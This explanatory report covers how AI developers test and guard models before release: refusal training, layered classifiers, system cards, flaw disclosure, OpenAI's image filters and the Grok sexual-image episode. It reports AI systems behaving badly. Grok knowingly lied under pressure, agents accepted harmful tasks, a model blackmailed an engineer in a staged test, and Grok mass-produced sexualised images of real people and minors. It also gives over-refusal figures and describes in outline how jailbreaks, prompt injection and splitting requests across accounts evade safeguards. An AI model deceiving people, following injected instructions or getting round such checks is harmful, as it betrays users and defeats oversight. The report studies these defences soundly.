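# How AI developers handle model weaknesses before release: content filters, system cards and flaw reports

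## Models, products, system cards and flaw reports: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a given text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google adjusts these by training the program on a very large body of text and then on examples of better and worse answers. The knowledge that makes a model useful to a chemist or a programmer also makes it useful to someone planning an attack. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to refuse such requests and by adding checks around it in the product that people use. Both measures sometimes fail, so developers attack their own systems before release, publish part of what they learn in a document called a system card, and in some cases take reports from outsiders who find flaws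 the tests missed.

### Why a trained refusal can fail

ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a model that runs inside it. The product adds user accounts, filters, tools such as web search, staff who investigate abuse, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input. A model-level vulnerability is a weakness in the trained model, so it is present wherever the model is used, including in the software of companies that rent access through a programming interface (API). Application-level safeguards, the protections around the model, are not always present in all of these places. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model does not cover one of its APIs.

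In refusal training, the developer collects requests that the model should decline and rewards the responses it wants, which adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse similar requests. This doesn't store a list of forbidden topics in the weights, and it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. The model generalises from a finite set of examples, but people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, so the model answers some requests it should refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

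More training can make a model refuse far more harmful requests. OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts against its models with no other protection switched on. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Sol's figure exaggerates its weakness in ordinary use, because the programs that wrote the prompts were targeting earlier GPT models. Astra's figure is more impressive because half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had kept out of its training. Even so, OpenAI thinks any model built by deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined, as UKTN reported in *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

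A developer could make a model refuse anything that looks doubtful, but this leads to over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, the score for safe handling of the most severe prompts rose from 0.943 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 with Astra, while the share of harmless prompts wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. By most standards, the safety gain was worth the extra refusals.

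Models that act as agents, reading web pages or email and then doing things on a user's behalf, are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. This can happen because the model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text in the same stream, and has to infer which instructions to follow. The victim is the user, who in a jailbreak is normally the attacker. Developers look for both weaknesses by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail.

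### One request through the product

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT why the cells in an experiment with a respiratory virus keep dying. Both a virologist and a person trying to make a weapon may need the answer. OpenAI says it restricts the help it gives the general public with troubleshooting such experiments. Its arrangement for Astra is specific to OpenAI, but it contains most of the parts that other developers use.

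The product first applies restrictions based on the account, regardless of the question. A vetted laboratory may belong to a trusted access programme, which gives it looser restrictions, while the model refuses more often for an account with a record of suspicious requests. A new account has no record, and the product cannot establish who is using any account. OpenAI counts stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

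The text then goes to an input classifier, a small, fast program that sorts messages by topic. It identifies the question as biology but does not assess whether it is dangerous, and it may miss a request that conceals its subject. Because it processes only the request, it also cannot take the model's answer into account.

Next, the model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents or web pages involved. This is more context than the input classifier uses. The model can answer, refuse, or give general guidance without the risky detail. It usually has no information from outside the conversation unless the product supplies it, so someone can hide a harmful project from it by splitting the project into innocent-looking questions across several accounts.

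For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers, which read the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. If the pattern resembles those that precede harmful content, the product pauses the answer on the user's screen until a separate check blocks it or lets it continue. Each model needs newly trained classifiers because the internal patterns differ between models.

An output classifier examines the answer. OpenAI uses a language model trained to compare the answer with a written policy and sort it into a taxonomy of threats, and it blocks answers in the high-risk categories. This can catch harmful answers to disguised questions that got past an input filter. (OpenAI's image generator also has filters on both sides of generation.) In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a report on two freely available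 classifiers of this type, the company's internal version labelled 52.2% of test items correctly. The scoring was strict, since each item came with several policies and one wrong verdict among them counted as a failure. The same report describes this kind of classifier as slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose what it examines, and sometimes runs the check while the conversation continues instead of holding the answer back.

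Later review can find patterns that no single exchange reveals. When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes people check its activity for repeated attempts to get harmful answers or a gradual shift towards harmful requests. By then, the user has already received the model's answers. Reviewers also may not know which user to look at, because a business that serves thousands of customers through the API can appear as one account unless it attaches an identifier to each customer's requests.

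After a review, the developer may tighten filtering for a user, invite them to apply for trusted access, remove their access to some capabilities, or ban them. OpenAI calls this enforcement a "coarse tool" because defenders and researchers do much of the same work as attackers. Enforcement also cannot retrieve information that someone has already copied, and a banned person can try again under another name.

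### Independent and overlapping failures

How much a developer gains by combining such layers depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attacks, of which 100 (10%) beat the model alone and 50 (5%) get past the filter alone. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 5% of the 100 attacks that beat the model, so 5 of the 1,000 (0.5%) get through both. If instead all 50 attacks that the filter misses also beat the model, then 50 (5%) get through, the same as with the filter alone.

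The separate scores are identical in both cases. In general,

P(attack succeeds) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model has failed).

The last term is 5% under independence and 50% under complete overlap, and a developer can learn its actual value only by testing the model and the filter together. We should expect some overlap. If the model and the filter learned from the same examples, the same unfamiliar phrasing may defeat both, and an attacker who can see which attempts fail will search for such phrasings. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. That is the right aim, but separate training alone does not show how often both still fail on the same request.

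Adding components does not always add protection either. In OpenAI's product, a slow classifier checks only what a fast one passes on. If the fast one misses 2% of attacks and the slow one wrongly clears 3% of the rest (invented figures again), the pair misses just under 5%, more than either would alone. Developers accept this to save computation, and OpenAI reduces the misses by letting any one of several fast classifiers trigger the slow one.

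Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who succeeds on 0.5% of attempts and makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 5% per attempt, the chance is above 99%. Bans and account limits matter largely because they reduce the number of attempts. But a single success may not be worth much. OpenAI assumes that a would-be bioweapon maker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one answer that gets past one layer of safeguards.

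### System cards, and what their numbers measure

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a release: the tests, the safeguards and the known limits. It developed from the shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every trained model come with a record of one or two pages, in nine sections, covering its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. The format spread on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards. According to Fakier, in *System Cards Go Hard*, the term "system card" came into use at Meta and then, in 2022, at OpenAI for the image generator DALL-E 2, though Fakier does not insist on who used it first. OpenAI published a system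 card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic took up the practice. The new name reflects a shift in subject from the model alone to the model as deployed. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers resistance to prompt injection with safeguards on, and also a staged scenario in which Opus 4 was prone to blackmail an engineer. OpenAI now updates its cards after publication. It revised the Astra card three times in September 2026, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test, and its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for later versions.

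The developer writes the system card and chooses what to include. The safeguards chapter for Astra is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers. That is a reasonable ground for withholding them, but it means outsiders cannot check the release decision against the full evidence.

Readers of a system card need to know which safeguards the developer had switched on during each test. OpenAI's jailbreak scores for Astra include a refusal rate of 91.5% on cyber attacks, so 8.5% of the attacks succeeded against the model. The card also reports an 8.5% attack success rate for prompt injection, but the two figures measure very different things. The jailbreak figure is for the bare model, without the classifiers that a real attacker would also face. The injection figure comes from the testing company Gray Swan, which attacked a version with safeguards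 enabled and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI had already published the 91.5% figure two days before release in *Path to Astra* (2026), but readers of that announcement have to infer from the surrounding text that it describes only the bare model.

Bare-model tests are still useful because filters differ between products and sometimes fail, but estimating what an attacker would get from ChatGPT requires testing the whole system. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. SecureBio also tested the model's capabilities, where a high score indicates danger, by switching the classifiers off and, for some tasks, using a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals.

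### Reporting a flaw

Outsiders keep finding weaknesses after release, and software security has a long-standing procedure for handling them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the developer, who gets an agreed or customary period to repair it before the finder publishes. The delay withholds the details from attackers while the developer works on a repair, and the prospect of publication gives the developer a reason to act. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered such reports since 1988, usually with an embargo of a few months during which the finder could still warn other affected companies. The procedure rests on the premise, stated in CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, that vendors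 have "no monopoly" on discovering flaws in their own products.

The procedure depends on there being something to repair. A software bug is usually in a specific piece of code, and the attack stops working once a programmer changes that code. AI products contain plenty of these ordinary bugs. When a US government testing centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take remote control of a session, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The dozen or more weaknesses that AISI found in OpenAI's biological safeguards required broader changes to the product, enforcement and the training of classifiers, over repeated rounds of testing.

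A model's weakness also tends to come back in another form. The developer can train the model or a filter on a reported jailbreak and its variations, but what the model or filter learns to block is still a generalisation from those examples. Before Astra's release, known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. Searches for new techniques then found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI also had to mitigate.

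People disagree about how much this should change disclosure. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. That can be true even if Google is right that new classes will keep appearing, and a quick partial fix is still a good reason to accept the report.

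The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, so a private report to one of them leaves the rest exposed. Severity is also harder to judge than for a software bug, because it depends on where and how the model is deployed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI listed both problems as open questions in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Researchers proposed a standard flaw report the same year, but *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 vendors it examined offered no reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

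## ChatGPT Images 2.5: filters before and after image generation

ChatGPT Images 2.5 is an image generator that OpenAI released on 8 September 2026. It creates images from users' descriptions and edits images they upload. At the time, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image products, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). OpenAI published a system card on the same day, with test results for the generator and its filters working together. The card lists results separately for each type of harmful content, so readers can estimate how heavily the product relies on its filters and where the filters are weakest.

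Software developers can choose between a small model built for speed (Flare) and a larger one built for quality (Sunburst), according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*. Both belong to a line of image generators that began in March 2025 with a model covered by OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which could already produce photorealistic pictures and edit uploaded ones. Images 2.5 is more realistic than its predecessor, Images 2.0, so without safeguards it could make more convincing deepfakes, meaning fabricated images of real people, places or events. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists political and sexual deepfakes among the dangers.

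### The order of the checks

OpenAI uses classifiers to remove or reduce harmful material in the training data, such as sexual content involving minors, but this alone does not make the model safe. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card*, which covers a competing generator, assumes that image models can produce harmful output despite filtered data and classifiers. OpenAI evidently assumes something similar, because it also checks the request, the material that goes into the generator, and the picture that comes out.

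A language model checks each request against OpenAI's policy before the image model receives anything, and refuses requests that break the rules. This saves compute, since no image is generated for a refused request. In April 2026, OpenAI said that text classifiers did this check. It now describes "safety prompts", which are presumably written instructions to the language model. If so, OpenAI can change a rule by editing the instructions, without training a new classifier.

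A request that passes goes on to the image system, where OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model. OpenAI trained this separate AI model to reason about the company's content policies and the intent behind a request. It checks all the text and images that the generator is about to use and stops the process if any of them breaks those policies.

Images 2.5 also analyses an uploaded picture and the user's instructions in combination, a step that OpenAI did not describe for Images 2.0. An ordinary photograph of a colleague is harmless, and so is a request to change someone's clothes in a picture of a fictional character. A request to undress the colleague is not, and a filter that examined the photograph and the words separately might miss it. (Edits of this kind caused much of the trouble with Grok's image editor, the next case.)

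Finally, the safety reasoning model checks the finished image before the user sees it. Image generators add many details that the user didn't request, so an acceptable request can still produce an unacceptable image. But the same model checks both the inputs and the output, so if it fails to recognise a type of content in an uploaded photograph, it may also miss that content in the generated image.

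OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate figures for the prompt and image filters. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, then worked out which images each filter would have stopped. An automated grader judged every image ten times, and by consensus 685 violated policy. The image filter caught 598 of these (87.3%) and the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

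The image filter missed 87 images. If the two filters had failed independently, the prompt filter would have caught about 77% of those, or 67 images. It actually caught 60 (69%). Images that got past one filter were therefore somewhat harder for the other to catch, but the overlap was small, and having both filters was clearly worthwhile.

OpenAI applies an additional policy on biology because a picture can contain a diagram or a page of written instructions. A bioweapons expert who reviewed pictures from Images 2.0 for OpenAI found a limited number accurate enough that they might help a novice. For Images 2.5, the company took biology and cybersecurity questions from its tests of language models, had the image models write their reasoning and answers inside a picture, and graded only the final answers. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the capability level OpenAI calls High, but the company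 kept the stricter biological safeguards as a precaution.

Under this policy, the safety reasoning model checks every input and output for dangerous biological content. OpenAI reports that the model's recall (the share of dangerous images it flags) and precision (the share of flagged images that are dangerous) are comparable to those of its text filters. OpenAI gives neither number, so the claim is hard to assess. Its account reviews for biological misuse of text models also cover images.

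### What the adversarial test found

For the September test, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce prohibited images and ran them through the complete system. For each prompt, the user would have received a safe image, no image, or an unsafe image. OpenAI used the same prompts to test Sunburst, Flare and the older Images 2.0.

With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. That last share was 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

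The 1.09% combines the behaviour of the generator with that of the filters. To estimate how well the filters did, it helps to leave out the prompts that ended in a safe image:

share caught = blocked ÷ (blocked + unsafe images shown)

For Sunburst, this gives 21.9 ÷ (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%. The table's last column shows the same calculation for each model and for the two categories where Sunburst's results differ most.

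| Prompts | Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| All | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93% |
| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93% |
| Sexual content | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Sexual content | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 99% |
| Sexual content | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 98% |
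| Wrongdoing | Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Wrongdoing | Flare | 87.3% | 9.4% | 3.27% | 74% |
| Wrongdoing | Images 2.0 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% | 80% |

The product relies on its filters most for sexual content. Only about one prompt in ten led to a safe image, and the filters stopped nearly all the others. If the share they caught fell from 99% to 98%, the rate of unsafe images would rise by about 0.9 percentage points, to nearly three times its present level. A company that offered the same generator without equally good filters could expect far more unsafe images.

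"Wrongdoing", which in OpenAI's table covers both violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, shows the opposite pattern. Nearly nine in ten prompts led to a safe image, so the filters had far fewer cases to catch, but they missed about a fifth of them. In Sunburst's other categories, which include hate, violence, self-harm and politics, the filters caught between 94% and 100%. OpenAI does not explain why wrongdoing is harder to catch. One plausible reason is that nudity is visible in the image, whereas an official-looking document may be a film prop or part of a fraud, and its purpose has to be inferred.

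A product can be just as safe overall even if its filters catch a smaller share of violating images. Images 2.0 had a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasoned about the request and could search the web before making a picture. OpenAI trained this mode to turn prohibited requests into acceptable images. In the April test, 6.7% of its images violated policy, against 22.0% in the standard mode. The filters then caught only 87.5% of the violating images, against 96.1% in the standard mode, probably because the training had removed the blatant violations, which are easy to catch, and left the subtle ones. The share of all images that were either harmless or caught was almost identical, at 99.2% for the thinking mode and 99.1% for the standard one.

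Even so, wrongdoing has Sunburst's highest rate of unsafe images of any category, at 2.86%, so it is the obvious place for OpenAI to start if it wants to reduce the number of unsafe images in this test.

### How far to trust the share caught

The main weakness of the calculation is that some blocked prompts might have produced safe images. OpenAI labels the column "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but its definition covers any test prompt that the filters stopped. When the product refuses a request before generation, there is no image to grade. The April figures do not have this problem, because OpenAI generated the images first and counted only those that the grader judged to be violations.

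If half of the blocked prompts would have produced something harmless, the share Sunburst caught would fall from 95% to 91% overall and from 78% to 64% for wrongdoing, but would stay at about 99% for sexual content. Probably fewer than half of the blocks were unnecessary. In April, 22.0% of the images from Images 2.0 violated policy, and in September, 24.7% of prompts to the same model ended in a block or an unsafe image. The tests differ, so this is only a rough check, but the two figures would probably be further apart if most blocks were unnecessary.

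The counts behind some of the percentages are also small. OpenAI does not publish the counts for the September test, but the smallest totals that reproduce its percentages are 193 prompts for sexual content and 245 for wrongdoing. With those totals, the filters would have missed one unsafe sexual image from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0. For wrongdoing, they would have missed seven, eight and six, respectively.

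With Sunburst, the filters stopped 25 of the 32 wrongdoing prompts that did not end in a safe image, or 78%. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is about 61% to 89%, compared with about 97% to nearly 100% for sexual content. The 78% is therefore imprecise, but the gap between the two categories is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI compared each new model with Images 2.0 using McNemar's test, which is designed for two systems given the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which both models had the same outcome and measures whether the remaining differences lean further in one direction than chance would explain. The smallest result that reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05 is six differing prompts, all in the same direction. Sunburst's drop from four unsafe sexual images to one is too small to reach that threshold. Even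 if Sunburst fixed three failures and introduced none, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided a quarter of the time.

None of the differences in the rate of unsafe images shown was statistically significant, either overall or in any category. OpenAI notes this when discussing the new models' "minor regressions", such as the slightly higher rates for wrongdoing, but it also applies to the improvements. Although the fall from 1.64% to 1.09% is encouraging, the test does not establish that Sunburst lets through fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0 did.

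There is better evidence that the generator itself improved. Overall, both new models produced significantly more safe images than Images 2.0, and the filters blocked significantly fewer of their prompts. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. Twelve were significant, and all of them showed more safe images or fewer blocks. The comparisons are not independent, but this is still more than chance would normally produce.

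These results all depend on automated labels, which OpenAI acknowledges may contain errors. A few wrong labels could easily double or halve a count of seven, though they would hardly affect the figure of 77% for prompts that led to safe images. The rates also depend on the choice of test. In April, 27 of the 3,112 images that Images 2.0 produced in its standard mode were unsafe and got past both filters, a rate of 0.87%. In September, OpenAI gave the rate for Images 2.0 as 1.64%. The difference may come from the prompts, the grading or the product's configuration. It is larger than the difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst in the September test, so it would be a mistake to compare one model's April figure with another's September figure.

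The test also contains only prompts designed to cause trouble, so it does not measure over-refusal. If the filters blocked one legitimate request in a thousand, they would stop millions of images a week, and none of those errors would appear in the table. The prompts are fixed too, whereas a determined person changes a prompt after each refusal. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), for example, reports that the security company obtained sexualised images of real people from an earlier version of ChatGPT.

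The published table also has no separate row for the higher-risk categories involving minors, although OpenAI runs several sets of evaluations for them. The 99% for sexual content therefore does not show how well the product prevents sexual images of children.

### Why the failure rate does not apply to weekly volume

It is tempting to multiply 1.09% by 3 billion and conclude that ChatGPT shows people about 33 million unsafe images a week. That would be wrong, because the 1.09% applies only to prompts that OpenAI designed to produce prohibited images. Most people are asking for birthday cards, product photographs and the like. A better estimate would be:

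unsafe images shown = requests × share that seek prohibited images × share of those that succeed

OpenAI does not publish the share of requests that resemble the test prompts. If it were one in 10,000, 3 billion requests would lead to about 3,300 unsafe images a week. If it were one in 1,000, the figure would be about 33,000. Both shares are hypothetical, and the system card does not indicate which is more realistic.

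Even with the middle term, the estimate would be rough. The success rate for real misuse depends on what people ask for, since Sunburst's failure rate is about eight times as high for wrongdoing as for political images. Real users may be less skilled than OpenAI's testers, or more persistent. The formula also leaves out ordinary requests that may produce an unsafe image by accident. The count of 3 billion images created excludes blocked requests and includes images made with other models in OpenAI's API. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* that this number is OpenAI's own and has not been independently audited.

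The number of images is growing. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from 4 November, put it at 4 billion a week. The new version can make animated GIFs and, as ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported, keep reference pictures so that users need not upload them each time. Both features give the filters something new to check, since any frame of an animation may be a problem and a stored photograph may be combined with a much later request. OpenAI lists a separate system card for Images 2.6. It limited the September findings to the models and safeguards it had tested, so they should not be applied to the new version.

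### Provenance marks on the finished image

OpenAI's filters have no effect on an image once a user has downloaded it. The remaining safeguard is provenance marking, which helps other people find out where the image came from. OpenAI applies two kinds of mark to acceptable images and to any unsafe ones that the filters miss.

C2PA metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the picture. C2PA is an industry standard, so a social network or a news organisation can read the metadata automatically and label the image as AI-generated. The metadata can hold a detailed record, but it is easy to lose because platforms often strip it from uploaded files and a screenshot creates a new file without it.

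Google DeepMind's SynthID is an invisible watermark in the image itself, so a suitable detector can find it even when the metadata is gone. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had described its own watermark only in general terms, along with internal tools for recognising its images. With Images 2.5, it adopted SynthID across ChatGPT, its API and its coding product, Codex. Sharing a watermark with another large developer should make detection simpler for everyone else. But The Next Web pointed out that invisible watermarks vary in how well they survive editing, and OpenAI's system card gives no detection rates for cropped, compressed or altered images.

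Using both marks makes sense because a screenshot that removes the metadata may leave the watermark intact. Either mark is good evidence that an image came from an AI product, but an image with neither may be a photograph, the output of a generator that adds no marks, or a ChatGPT image that has lost them.

The Next Web also argued that OpenAI's new option to share a prompt with an image works against provenance, because many people can then reproduce the same look. This seems a minor concern, since each person who reuses the prompt in ChatGPT gets a new image with its own marks.

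A more serious limit is that marking helps only with harms that depend on deception. When a fabricated picture of a politician circulates before an election, viewers can learn from a label that the event never happened, if the platform checks for the mark and displays the result. But a woman whose face appears in a sexual image is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake, so protecting her requires stopping the image before it leaves the product.

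## Grok: safeguards and safety documents added after release

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. People can use Grok in an app, on a website or through an API. They can also mention its account on X, which posts its answers and images publicly. In 2025, xAI published the model card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model. In January 2026, it restricted Grok's image editor after users had used it to make sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale.

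### Grok 4 and its late model card

xAI made Grok 4 available in its app and API on 9 July 2025. The announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), lists scores in science, mathematics and programming but no safety tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days later. That is the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. But Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found none eight days after the release, and xAI did not answer her question about whether one existed.

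Safety researchers at rival companies publicly objected to how xAI released Grok 4. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish safety documents, according to Futurism. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

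The criticism was fair, although the critics worked for competitors and Nolan noted that OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing the cards for them. xAI had published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had committed to being open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments.

The card later showed that Marks's question was a good one. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web product, while human experts score 22.1%. xAI says it added filters against help with biological weapons because the model is strong in biology. It does not say when it turned them on, so readers cannot tell whether the public had Grok 4 without them in July.

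Some problems became public before xAI released the card. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views first. When asked for its surname, it found an internet meme and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the system prompt and published the new wording. A developer can make this kind of fix within hours because the system prompt is only text. xAI also relied on the system prompt for much of Grok's protection against misuse.

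### The safeguards on Grok 4 Fast

xAI released Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker model, in September 2025. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes tests that xAI ran on a nearly final version before release. xAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of correct refusals, based on a policy against helping people who clearly intend serious harm.

xAI also puts a fixed block of safety instructions in front of every conversation on the API. Business customers normally write their own system prompts, and xAI appends these to its own text instead of letting them replace it. A customer can therefore add restrictions but cannot delete xAI's. The protection still depends on the model following the instructions, and the block includes a warning about jailbreaks for this reason.

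Grok's input filters, which are AI models, reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) adds that the company trained its filters on a mix of artificial and real user data and had Grok generate attacks on them.

The two earlier cards report the same tests of misuse:

| Test | What the figure counts | Grok 4 (API) | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning |
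|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Requests answered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak in the user's message | Requests answered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak in the system prompt | Requests answered | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentHarm | Malicious agent tasks accepted, with no jailbreak | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| AgentDojo | Successful prompt injections | 2% | 0% | 3% |

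The 0% scores are rounded, and xAI's set contains thousands of requests. If it had 5,000, a model could answer 24 of them and still score 0%. The model also carried out harmful tasks as an agent much more often than it answered harmful questions. xAI reports the agent results only without jailbreaks, although the AgentHarm benchmark includes jailbreaks.

xAI credits the safety instructions with a large reduction in harmful answers but gives no figure for the model without them. This is the reverse of the problem with OpenAI's jailbreak scores for Astra, which describe the bare model. A reader of xAI's card cannot estimate what would happen if the instructions failed. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers who rent the model through its cloud service, gives a less favourable picture. The company's own evaluations found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered in the same way, with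 lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Both sets of results may be correct, since the prompts differed and the safeguards may have too.

The tests also leave out several harms. The refusal test for Grok 4 Fast covers twelve kinds of crime, including the creation of CSAM, hacking, terrorism and the production of illegal drugs, but not the creation of sexual images of adults without their consent. Grok has a filter for self-harm but no test result for it, and no test measures over-refusal. Every test uses text or agent tasks, so none measures how Grok responds to requests to make or edit pictures.

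xAI found that Grok 4 Fast knowingly made false statements on 47% of the questions in a test of honesty under pressure, or 63% with reasoning switched off. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut these rates to 21% and 54%. xAI did not include that instruction in the deployed system prompt, but recommended it to developers whose applications depend on truthfulness.

### The image editor

In late December 2025, xAI added an "edit image" button to X that let users alter any image on the platform with Grok, including photographs of people who had no part in the conversation. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, based on an AFP report, says the button appeared just before Christmas, while The Independent dates the feature to 29 December.

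Users asked Grok to undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and its account posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that demand surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

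By 2 January, Grok had published images on X of minors in minimal clothing, apparently in breach of xAI's own acceptable use policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse material, discovered that people had also used the standalone Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

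Three groups estimated the scale:

- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images from around the turn of the year. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. In 2%, a Google model judged that someone looked 18 or younger, though that figure covers all images, sexualised or not.
- Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through one AI model that looked for women and another that looked for sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
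- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With AI-assisted classification, it counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 as likely showing children. Scaled up, these counts give about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children.

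The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and it counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. The 3 million therefore includes an unknown number of harmless pictures, such as edits people made to photographs of themselves.

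Sampling error is negligible for the larger figure. For the images of children, the 95% confidence interval, based on a count of 101, is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could shift the total further. Even the lowest of these numbers represents a serious failure. All three studies covered only images posted on X, so they missed any that people made privately in the app.

### The restrictions, and whether they worked

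X first responded by warning users, without changing the image editor. At the start of January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

On 8 January (9 January according to The Independent), X limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for premium features. The number of images fell significantly. But the restriction did not check content, so subscribers could presumably still make the same pictures.

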